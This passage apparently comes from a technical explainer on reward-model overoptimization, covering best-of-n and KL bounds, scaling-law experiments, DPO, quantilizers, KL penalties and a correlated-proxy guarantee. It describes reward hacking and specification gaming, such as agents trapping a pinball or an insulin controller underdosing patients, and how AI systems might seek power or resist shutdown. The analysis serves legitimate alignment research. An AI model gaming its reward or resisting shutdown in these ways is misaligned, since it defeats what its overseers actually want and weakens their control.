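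Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a square-root limit on the gain for a wide class of scores. If the scores under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian (roughly, if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ²), no policy with a divergence of K nats from the reference can gain more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2K}$. A better training algorithm can't exceed this limit. Only a reference policy whose scores have heavier tails could allow a larger gain for the same divergence.

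The KL formula for best-of-n given earlier follows from a short calculation. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of reference responses that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, whereas the best of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density under best-of-n. Since ln u averages −1/n there,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

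This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, close to 3.44, the highest average possible at 5.9 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely responses. At most, best-of-n can always return the better one, which moves the policy by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice.

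### The rise and fall in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured the whole curve in 2022. They used GPT-3 series models, which are small and weak by 2026 standards, but researchers still use the study's design and compare new results with its curves.

A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, and tracked the gold model's scores.

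The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the gains erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Its formula is unlikely to hold very near the start, where the slope would be infinite.

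The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve then predicted the results well for up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

They attribute the falling part of the curve mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data. They argue that if independent, normally distributed errors were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy. They did not separately measure the proxy's errors inside and outside its training data. Dai and colleagues later found that a proxy agreed with a gold model much less often on unsupported responses, which fits this explanation.

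Mroueh derives a ceiling on true gain by assuming that the proxy overrates responses by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the drift. If the theorem's two measures of drift are treated as equal, the ceiling is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2K}-\delta K$. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.25, it peaks at a gain of 2 at 8 nats and returns to zero at 32. In terms of d, it is d(1.41 − 0.25d), which has the same form as the best-of-n curve. Without the assumption about growing errors, the ceiling would be only the square root term, which keeps rising.

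Results for individual prompts are much more erratic than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The gold model makes mistakes too, so the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from another reward model. Gao and colleagues note that it does not capture any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

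### What changed the curve and what did not

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. As the proxy grew, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy size and vary only β. From these trends, they could predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

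More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies of every size then improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. With fewer comparisons, all of them did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

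The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The larger policy did start with a higher gold score, and it gained less from optimization. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger policies.

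Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or overoptimization. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score but still add to the divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the optimization pressure that different methods apply. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

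The researchers left out the usual KL penalty in most of their runs. Adding it raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the training early would have. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their training method also limited how far each update could move the policy, which slowed its drift from the starting point even without the penalty.

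The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same rise and fall as the recurring shape of training runs that use human feedback.

### How much optimization the data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) return to the effect of data, for which Gao and colleagues had no formula. They ask how large the KL budget should be when the proxy is trained on M comparisons.

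Their theoretical model is a simple selection problem. There is a large collection of possible responses, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. Labelers compare M pairs, and the policy must pick a suitable response with no other information about the rewards. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average is the mean of the distribution. For any policy within K nats of it, the average gain in true reward is at most

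$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with K comes from the budget because, as before, moving K nats away from a policy with normally distributed rewards can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only an average reward in expectation. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws. The expected maximum grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, as it did in the optimizer's curse, but here the draws are true rewards instead of errors.

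If 1% of responses suit a given prompt, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.17σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise this ceiling by about 12%, to 4.69σ. The ceiling applies whether or not the labels are noisy, and however the designers fit the proxy. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, when the budget and the amount of data are large, a suitable dataset and proxy can get within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Their construction compares every pair in a small set of responses to rank the whole set, but labelers seldom collect preference data this way.

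The budget K should grow like ln(pM), so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats. Slower growth leaves possible gains unused, and faster growth risks overoptimization. Because p is hard to measure for a real dataset, this rule gives designers a growth rate for the budget but not a starting value.

The theory gives a ceiling that stays flat once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), but it does not predict a decline. In its construction, a response's proxy score is its expected reward given the comparisons, which is Smith and Winkler's remedy. A response that no one has compared therefore gets an average score, and optimizing the proxy harder cannot lower the expected true reward. Ordinary reward models are not built this way and may give a very high score to a response unlike anything in their data. The decline in experiments must come from such errors, which the theory leaves out.

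To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the earlier design with newer and larger models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters was the gold standard, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 300 per prompt. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

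For the smallest proxy with perfect labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The results were similar for larger proxies, for noisy labels that reversed about a third of the comparisons, and for a method that approximates KL-penalized reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses. The gold scores for individual prompts were skewed, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the scores being normally distributed.

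The evidence is strong for sharply diminishing returns but weaker for the exact formula. Plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels were noisy. The two functions have almost the same shape for M between 600 and 300,000, so ten data points can hardly separate them. For the larger proxies, though, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better. The fits also describe the height of the peak, so they don't directly test whether the best budget grows like ln(pM). The researchers located each peak using the gold score, which designers of a real system don't have.

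### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method that skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. Because DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

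Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate typically rose and then fell. With loose KL limits, the best results came after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about equally well.

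The explanation is again missing data, since these methods constrain only the responses that appear in the comparisons. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison that favors A over B and one that favors B over A. The DPO loss is then lowest for any policy that gives A and B equal probability. That includes both a policy that chooses each half the time and one that always chooses C, which nobody has rated. In a small simulation with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods lowered the probability of both compared sequences during training and moved a substantial share of it to sequences outside the data.

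## First view: pick at random among good options instead of taking the best

A strong search finds the highest-scoring option, which is often one the evaluator overrates. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed that a system instead pick at random from the better options among those a trusted source, such as a competent person, might choose. Taylor called such a system a quantilizer.

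MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of a system asked to cure cancer. A maximizer with a carelessly written goal might spread another fatal disease, because cancer rates would fall if more people died of something else. Hardly anyone would choose that plan, so a quantilizer based on human behavior would be unlikely to choose it.

### A cap on every action

A quantilizer starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which supplies the trusted behavior, and a fraction q. It ranks the possible actions by proxy score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability. It then draws one of these in proportion to its probability under $\pi_0$. With q = 1, this is plain imitation. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions the reference policy might take.

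An action that makes the cut becomes 1/q times as likely as before (or a little less, if it straddles the cutoff), and every other action drops to zero. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, where c is never negative. Writing $Q_q$ for the quantilizer's probabilities, the expected harm satisfies

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

With q = 10%, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much expected harm as the reference policy. This holds for any harm function, so the designers don't need to know what their proxy leaves out. But they still need a reference policy that does little harm on average, and they may not be able to get one.

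Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score of any policy guaranteed to keep expected harm within 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the harm function is. All the harm could come from any single action, so the guarantee requires that no action become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The policy with the highest average score under these caps gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

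A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, calls this theorem the important part of the work, since many other methods also keep a policy near a safe one. The theorem suits designers who have a safe policy but know nothing else about the possible harms. If they know more, another rule may be better. For example, if the proxy's errors grow fast enough toward the top of the ranking, it can be best to skip the highest-scoring actions as well as the low-scoring ones.

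### One harmful action in 10,000

Suppose the reference policy's proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 of its actions are harmful.

| Rule | Chance of harm | Average proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 1% | 2.67 |
| Best of 100 | 1% | 2.51 |
| Best of 100,000 | 99.995% | 4.38 |

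The best of 100,000 draws is almost certain to be harmful, because that many draws almost always include a harmful action, and the harmful action always scores highest. The best of 100 is about as safe as the 1% quantilizer. Best-of-n can pick an action only if one of the n draws produces it, so it never makes an action more than n times as likely as a single draw does. The quantilizer gets a slightly higher score under the same cap, but best-of-n with a small n is a good substitute and easier to run.

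A limit on KL divergence does not give the same protection. The 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference policy, but another policy with the same divergence could take the harmful action 57% of the time.

However, the cap only limits harm relative to the reference policy. A 1% chance of harm may be fine if the harm is a bad answer, but not if it is an irreversible accident. Over 1,000 similar decisions, the 1% quantilizer would cause harm about ten times on average, while the reference policy would probably cause none.

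### When the guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true objective into the proxy U and a hidden part that the designers left out. People demonstrate the task, and the hidden part costs them at most k on average. If the hidden part can only make an action worse than its proxy score, never better, a quantilizer's average true value is at least

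$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

Suppose each harmful action in the example above does 100 units of harm, so that k is 0.01. The guaranteed value is 1.65 for q = 10%, 1.93 for q = 3% and 1.67 for q = 1%, but −6.6 for q = 0.1%. Choosing q well therefore requires an estimate of k, which the designers may find hard to make.

Other assumptions favor other strategies. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, Carey shows that either plain imitation or plain maximization has the best guarantee. If both are unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Ordinary behavior might then be acceptable on average only because large gains offset large losses, and a quantilizer could keep the losses while dropping the gains. MIRI also mentions that quantilizers have this weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

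In a related post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that this last case applies to a fully general, autonomous system, because ordinary actions can have far-reaching effects. He leaves open whether some narrower but valuable tasks would satisfy Taylor's assumption.

The post also explains why adding a reward for imitation to the proxy can fail. An agent that maximizes the combined score usually settles on one action. If the range of actions is continuous, the reference policy gives each action zero probability, so the policy's good average behavior puts no limit on how harmful that one action might be.

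### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. He ranked human demonstrations by proxy score and trained networks to imitate the top fraction q, which he varied from 50% down to 1%. For comparison, he trained networks on all the demonstrations and used reinforcement learning to train agents on the proxy.

| Task | Proxy | True objective | Demonstrations | What the proxy-trained agent did |
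| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers did better on the true objective than the proxy-trained agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger fractions were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper.

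The results don't match the theory either, since quantilization worked best in Hopper but only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. Carey points out that his networks only approximate a true quantilizer, because they learn from a sample of demonstrations. A 1% cut leaves about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, so a shortage of data may explain some of the difference.

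### False rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that sometimes observe a false reward. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward, so a robot that maximizes observed reward would stay in the shower forever.

Their quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and at most a fraction f of the states have false rewards. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of states offer a reward of δ or more. False states then make up at most f/(1 − δ) of the candidates, and the average true reward is at least

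$$\delta\left(1-\frac{f}{1-\delta}\right)$$

This lower bound is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states have false rewards, the quantilizer averages at least 0.94 of the maximum. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary agent may get almost nothing.

Not every kind of randomness helps. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others all lead to a second state, which has a false, slightly higher reward. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will nearly always end up in the second state. Everitt and colleagues' quantilizer picks at random among states rather than actions, so it has a one-half chance of reaching the good state.

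The researchers then ran agents for a million steps on a five-by-five grid, 100 times per setting. One tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One, two or four other tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest 0.1. The table gives the average true reward for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and for quantilizers with three thresholds.

| Good tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
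| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With four good tiles, a random pick among the five high-scoring ones should earn 0.72 on average, and the results are close to that. Individual runs vary widely, though, because a run that picks the false tile earns almost nothing. With one good tile, a random pick between it and the false tile should earn 0.45 on average, but all three quantilizers earned less, and the one with a threshold of 0.8 barely beat Q-learning. The formula recommends a threshold of 0.8 for a grid with one false tile in 25, but this grid doesn't meet the assumption that good states are plentiful.

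In these experiments, the random draw offers protection because good states outnumber false ones, not because it relies on anything like a trusted human. Everitt and colleagues think good states may also outnumber false ones in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle through the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer could give up 20% of its score and choose from many winning policies.

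### Tasks with many steps

Most tasks require a sequence of actions, and the harm may depend on the whole sequence. Suppose the reference policy takes five steps and has a 10% chance of taking a shortcut at each. One shortcut is harmless, but five in a row cause an accident, so the reference policy has an accident once in 100,000 runs. If the shortcut always scores highest, an agent that applies a 10% quantilizer at each step takes it every time and is certain to have the accident.

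Each step multiplies the cap by 1/q, so the cap on a sequence of T steps is $(1/q)^T$. With q = 10% and five steps, the cap is 100,000, which is too loose to be useful.

The agent could instead quantilize whole plans by ranking complete five-step plans by total score and drawing one from the top 10%. The chance of an accident would then be at most 1 in 10,000. But the agent must generate and score many complete plans before it acts, and predict how the world will respond to each. Selection is also weaker. If the scores of the five steps are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average total is 3.9, compared with 8.8 when the agent quantilizes each step.

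Applying the quantilizer at each step still limits the expected total harm to 1/q times that of the reference policy, if the total is the sum of separate harms that each depend on one step alone. A more general version, for tasks where actions affect later states, caps the occupancy measure, so that the agent visits no state more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. For a small task with known rules, a computer can find the best such policy efficiently. But the assumption of separate harms can fail badly. For example, an agent could write a malicious program one line at a time, even though no single line would do any harm.

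Everitt and colleagues found another problem with drawing whole policies at random. If many routes lead to one state with a false reward, most of the high-scoring policies may be different ways of reaching it, so a random draw would not protect the agent. They propose grouping policies by the states that supply their reward, then drawing from the groups in proportion to how many such states each has. This would require an agent to estimate the value of every policy, and the researchers describe the method as purely theoretical.

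### Whether quantilizers seek power

Quantilization is appealing partly because it might prevent a capable system from seizing resources or resisting shutdown, actions that would help it achieve almost any goal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that systems other than maximizers can also have these tendencies. They attribute the tendencies to retargetability, which is whether changing the goal can easily redirect the system's choices.

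Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the argument with Pac-Man. The character can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different values to these outcomes, and death has the highest value in only two of them. A maximizer with a randomly chosen goal therefore usually stays alive. They count survival as seeking power because it keeps more options open.

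The framework also covers quantilizers, which Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines with a uniform base distribution, where every outcome starts out equally likely. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer with q = 2/3 would pick one of the two best outcomes at random. It always survives if death ranks last and survives half the time otherwise, so no goal makes it more likely to die than to survive. Randomizing weakens the tendency to keep options open but doesn't reverse it.

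The uniform distribution is crucial here, because a trusted reference policy would not make all outcomes equally likely. If the reference policy seizes extra resources in 0.1% of cases, a 10% quantilizer does so in at most 1%, whatever its goal. It therefore isn't retargetable toward seizing resources. MIRI similarly argues that a quantilizer is less likely to adopt such plans if they are bizarre under the base distribution.

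This reply is sound, but it applies only to moderate selection. With q = 0.1%, the same calculation gives no limit. The reply also assumes that power-seeking is rare in the reference policy, but people often pursue money and influence. The incentive to seek power also remains, since even a system with a modest goal may be more likely to achieve that goal if nobody can switch the system off.

A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* asked whether a clever system could invent thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan, so that a random draw would probably land on one of them. It could if the base distribution gave every plan an equal chance. But if the draw follows the reference policy's probabilities, the variations together are at most 1/q times as likely as they are under the reference policy.

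### Satisficing and aspirations

Quantilization is related to satisficing, an older idea in which an agent accepts any option above some threshold, including extreme ones like Yudkowsky's flooded building. MIRI discusses the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since maximizing is a very effective way to pass a threshold. A quantilizer avoids this problem if its reference policy would almost never delegate to a maximizer.

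LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists among related proposals a series of posts on aspiration-based designs, which began in April 2024. In these designs, the agent is given a target range for the expected value of some quantity, and it chooses actions that keep the target within reach instead of maximizing anything.

In the earlier widget example, an agent that had to make exactly 15 widgets gained by removing all uncertainty, but an agent that only has to make the expected number 15 gains nothing from extra certainty. However, very different policies can meet the same expected target. If the possible totals run from 0 to 100 and the target is 60, an agent could aim for 60 every time, or it could pursue the most extreme plan 60% of the time and do nothing otherwise. The target allows both policies, so the agent needs further safety criteria to choose between them.

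A target of this kind doesn't require a trusted reference policy, which is the hardest part of a quantilizer to get. But the designers lose the guarantee about harms they haven't thought of, because nothing limits how much more likely a rare action can become.

### Building one

Language models make it easy to build a rough quantilizer. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests using a model trained on human text as the reference policy. The prompt describes a good person who wants to accomplish the task, the model writes many answers, and the system returns one of the best.

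Jermyn doubts that this method helps much. Selection makes the answers more useful only by making them less typical of the model, and the guarantee weakens at the same rate. The model might produce a rare, high-scoring answer by imitating an unusually capable person, or by imitating a deceptive AI posing as one. One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other goal-directed systems, not safer than the model they sample from. Another pointed out that the guarantee depends on a limit on the hidden cost, and Jermyn doubted that any useful limit exists.

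Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Picking from the top 1 in 1,000 requires generating about 1,000 answers, and halving q doubles that number. Designers could avoid generating so many for every request by training a second model to imitate the selected answers, which is essentially how Carey made his quantilizers.

Repeating this, with each new model as the reference policy for the next, turns the quantilizer into a strong optimizer. If every round keeps the top 10% and copies it perfectly, five rounds lead to the top 0.001% of the original distribution, and the cap is 100,000 again, as it was after five steps. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* describes a powerful search algorithm that works this way, repeatedly shifting its proposals toward the highest-scoring percentage.

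Published attempts to train a large model as a quantilizer seem to be rare or absent, even in 2025 and 2026. LessWrong's page on quantilizers, last edited in December 2024, describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In an online discussion of an essay from the research organization Forethought, a co-author said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Recent work on language models tends to keep best-of-n and correct its scores instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, lowers the scores of unusual responses before picking the best.

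## Second view: penalize distance from known behavior

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any one action can become. Developers of language models usually apply a softer restraint, which maximizes the proxy score but charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy. If R(y) is the proxy score of a response y, training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

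The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat of divergence. If β is 0.1, a change that adds 10 nats of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 1 point.

In practice, the training program computes the penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). In the usual arrangement, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each token's penalty is about β times the log-ratio of its new and old probabilities, while the reward model's score comes only at the end of the response. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, as Lambert explains, whereas group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt, adds it to the loss.

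### The policy that the penalty selects

The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential factor and then rescales:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives R(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. After substituting this for R(y) in the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

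$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum. The proof requires Z to be finite, but Z can be infinite for heavy-tailed scores. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same argument to an agent's whole sequence of states.

The same reweighting, with λ in place of 1/β, gave the highest average score within a fixed KL budget. A penalty and a budget therefore lead to the same family of policies, so designers can choose either how strongly to penalize drift or how much to allow.

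Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 tries, and this response scores 5 points more than the others, which all score the same. The best policy gives it 1.5% of the time with β = 1, 69% with β = 0.5, and 99.998% with β = 0.25. Always giving this response would put the policy at a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from the reference. At β = 0.25 the penalty for that is 2.3 points, less than half of the 5 points gained. A 10% quantilizer would give the response at most 0.1% of the time, whatever its score.

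If the scores have a limited range, the penalty keeps any response from becoming more than $e^{\text{range}/\beta}$ times as likely. But for a range of 5 points and β = 0.25, that cap is about 485 million.

### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

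For example, suppose R(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on the response being inoffensive. Before rescaling, the probability of a response with a 90% chance of being inoffensive is multiplied by 0.9, and that of a response with a 10% chance by 0.1. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are 0.81 and 0.01, as if two independent judges had each approved the response. A small β thus counts the same evidence several times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly notes that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the reward almost as certain truth.

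The Bayesian view also gives a reason for the penalty that does not depend on errors in the proxy. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Earlier researchers had seen milder forms of it, with less fluent and less varied text, in translation, summarization and code generation. Korbak and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from closeness to the target distribution. They note that another method, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results by minimizing a different divergence from such a target.

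However, the posterior is only as good as the reward model that supplies its evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are proxies, which language models can exploit, and that their account offers little help in choosing β. They also could not explain why the average reward in one large experiment grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The earlier calculation for normally distributed scores gives exactly this relationship, so one possible explanation is that the scores were close to normal and training stayed near the best available trade-off.

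The derivation doesn't show that the penalty protects the true objective. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the penalty had no measurable benefit over stopping early.

### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a penalty that does come with a guarantee. As before, a proxy is a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is above zero on the reference policy's behavior. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

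The reference policy solves two problems with earlier definitions. Optimizing the exact negative of the true reward gives terrible results, but nobody would call that reward a proxy, and requiring a positive correlation excludes it. Some earlier definitions also required the proxy's error to be small everywhere, which this one doesn't. The reference policy's own performance is also a natural threshold for failure, since designers whose optimized policy falls below it would have done better not to optimize at all.

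This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of reward hacking. The language models that learned to invent details or avoid answering still gained some gold reward overall, so the definition would exclude them.

A learned reward can meet the assumption if it is accurate enough on the reference policy's behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on that behavior is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

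Their main theorem bounds the gain in true reward from below. Let Δ be a policy's gain in average reward over the reference policy, and σ the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy.

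The proof starts by scaling both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the remainder can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

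Suppose r = 0.8, so √(1 − r²) = 0.6, and the policy has gained 2 standard deviations of proxy reward. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, the guaranteed true gain is (2 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or 1 standard deviation. If the divergence is 16, the bound is (2 − 0.6 × 4)/0.8, or −0.5, so the policy is no longer guaranteed to improve true reward. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 11.1. A policy can reach that divergence by raising the probability of a single behavior from one in 10,000 to about 3.3%.

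If the policy does anything that the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee. Even without such behavior, the bound may be of little use. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where some policy improves both rewards, but no policy has a bound above zero. Maximizing the bound is still safe because the reference policy has a bound of zero, so the worst outcome of perfect optimization is no improvement.

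### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The theorem uses the distance between occupancy measures, but the standard KL penalty compares the choices that two policies make in the same situation. For example, in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, a controller decides how much insulin to give a patient. The designers want healthy blood glucose, but their proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. An optimized controller gives slightly less insulin than the reference controller at each step. Every dose looks almost normal, but the shortfalls add up and move the patient's typical glucose level far outside the healthy range. A penalty on doses is small in this case, but a penalty on the occupancy measure is large because the reference controller rarely lets glucose reach such levels.

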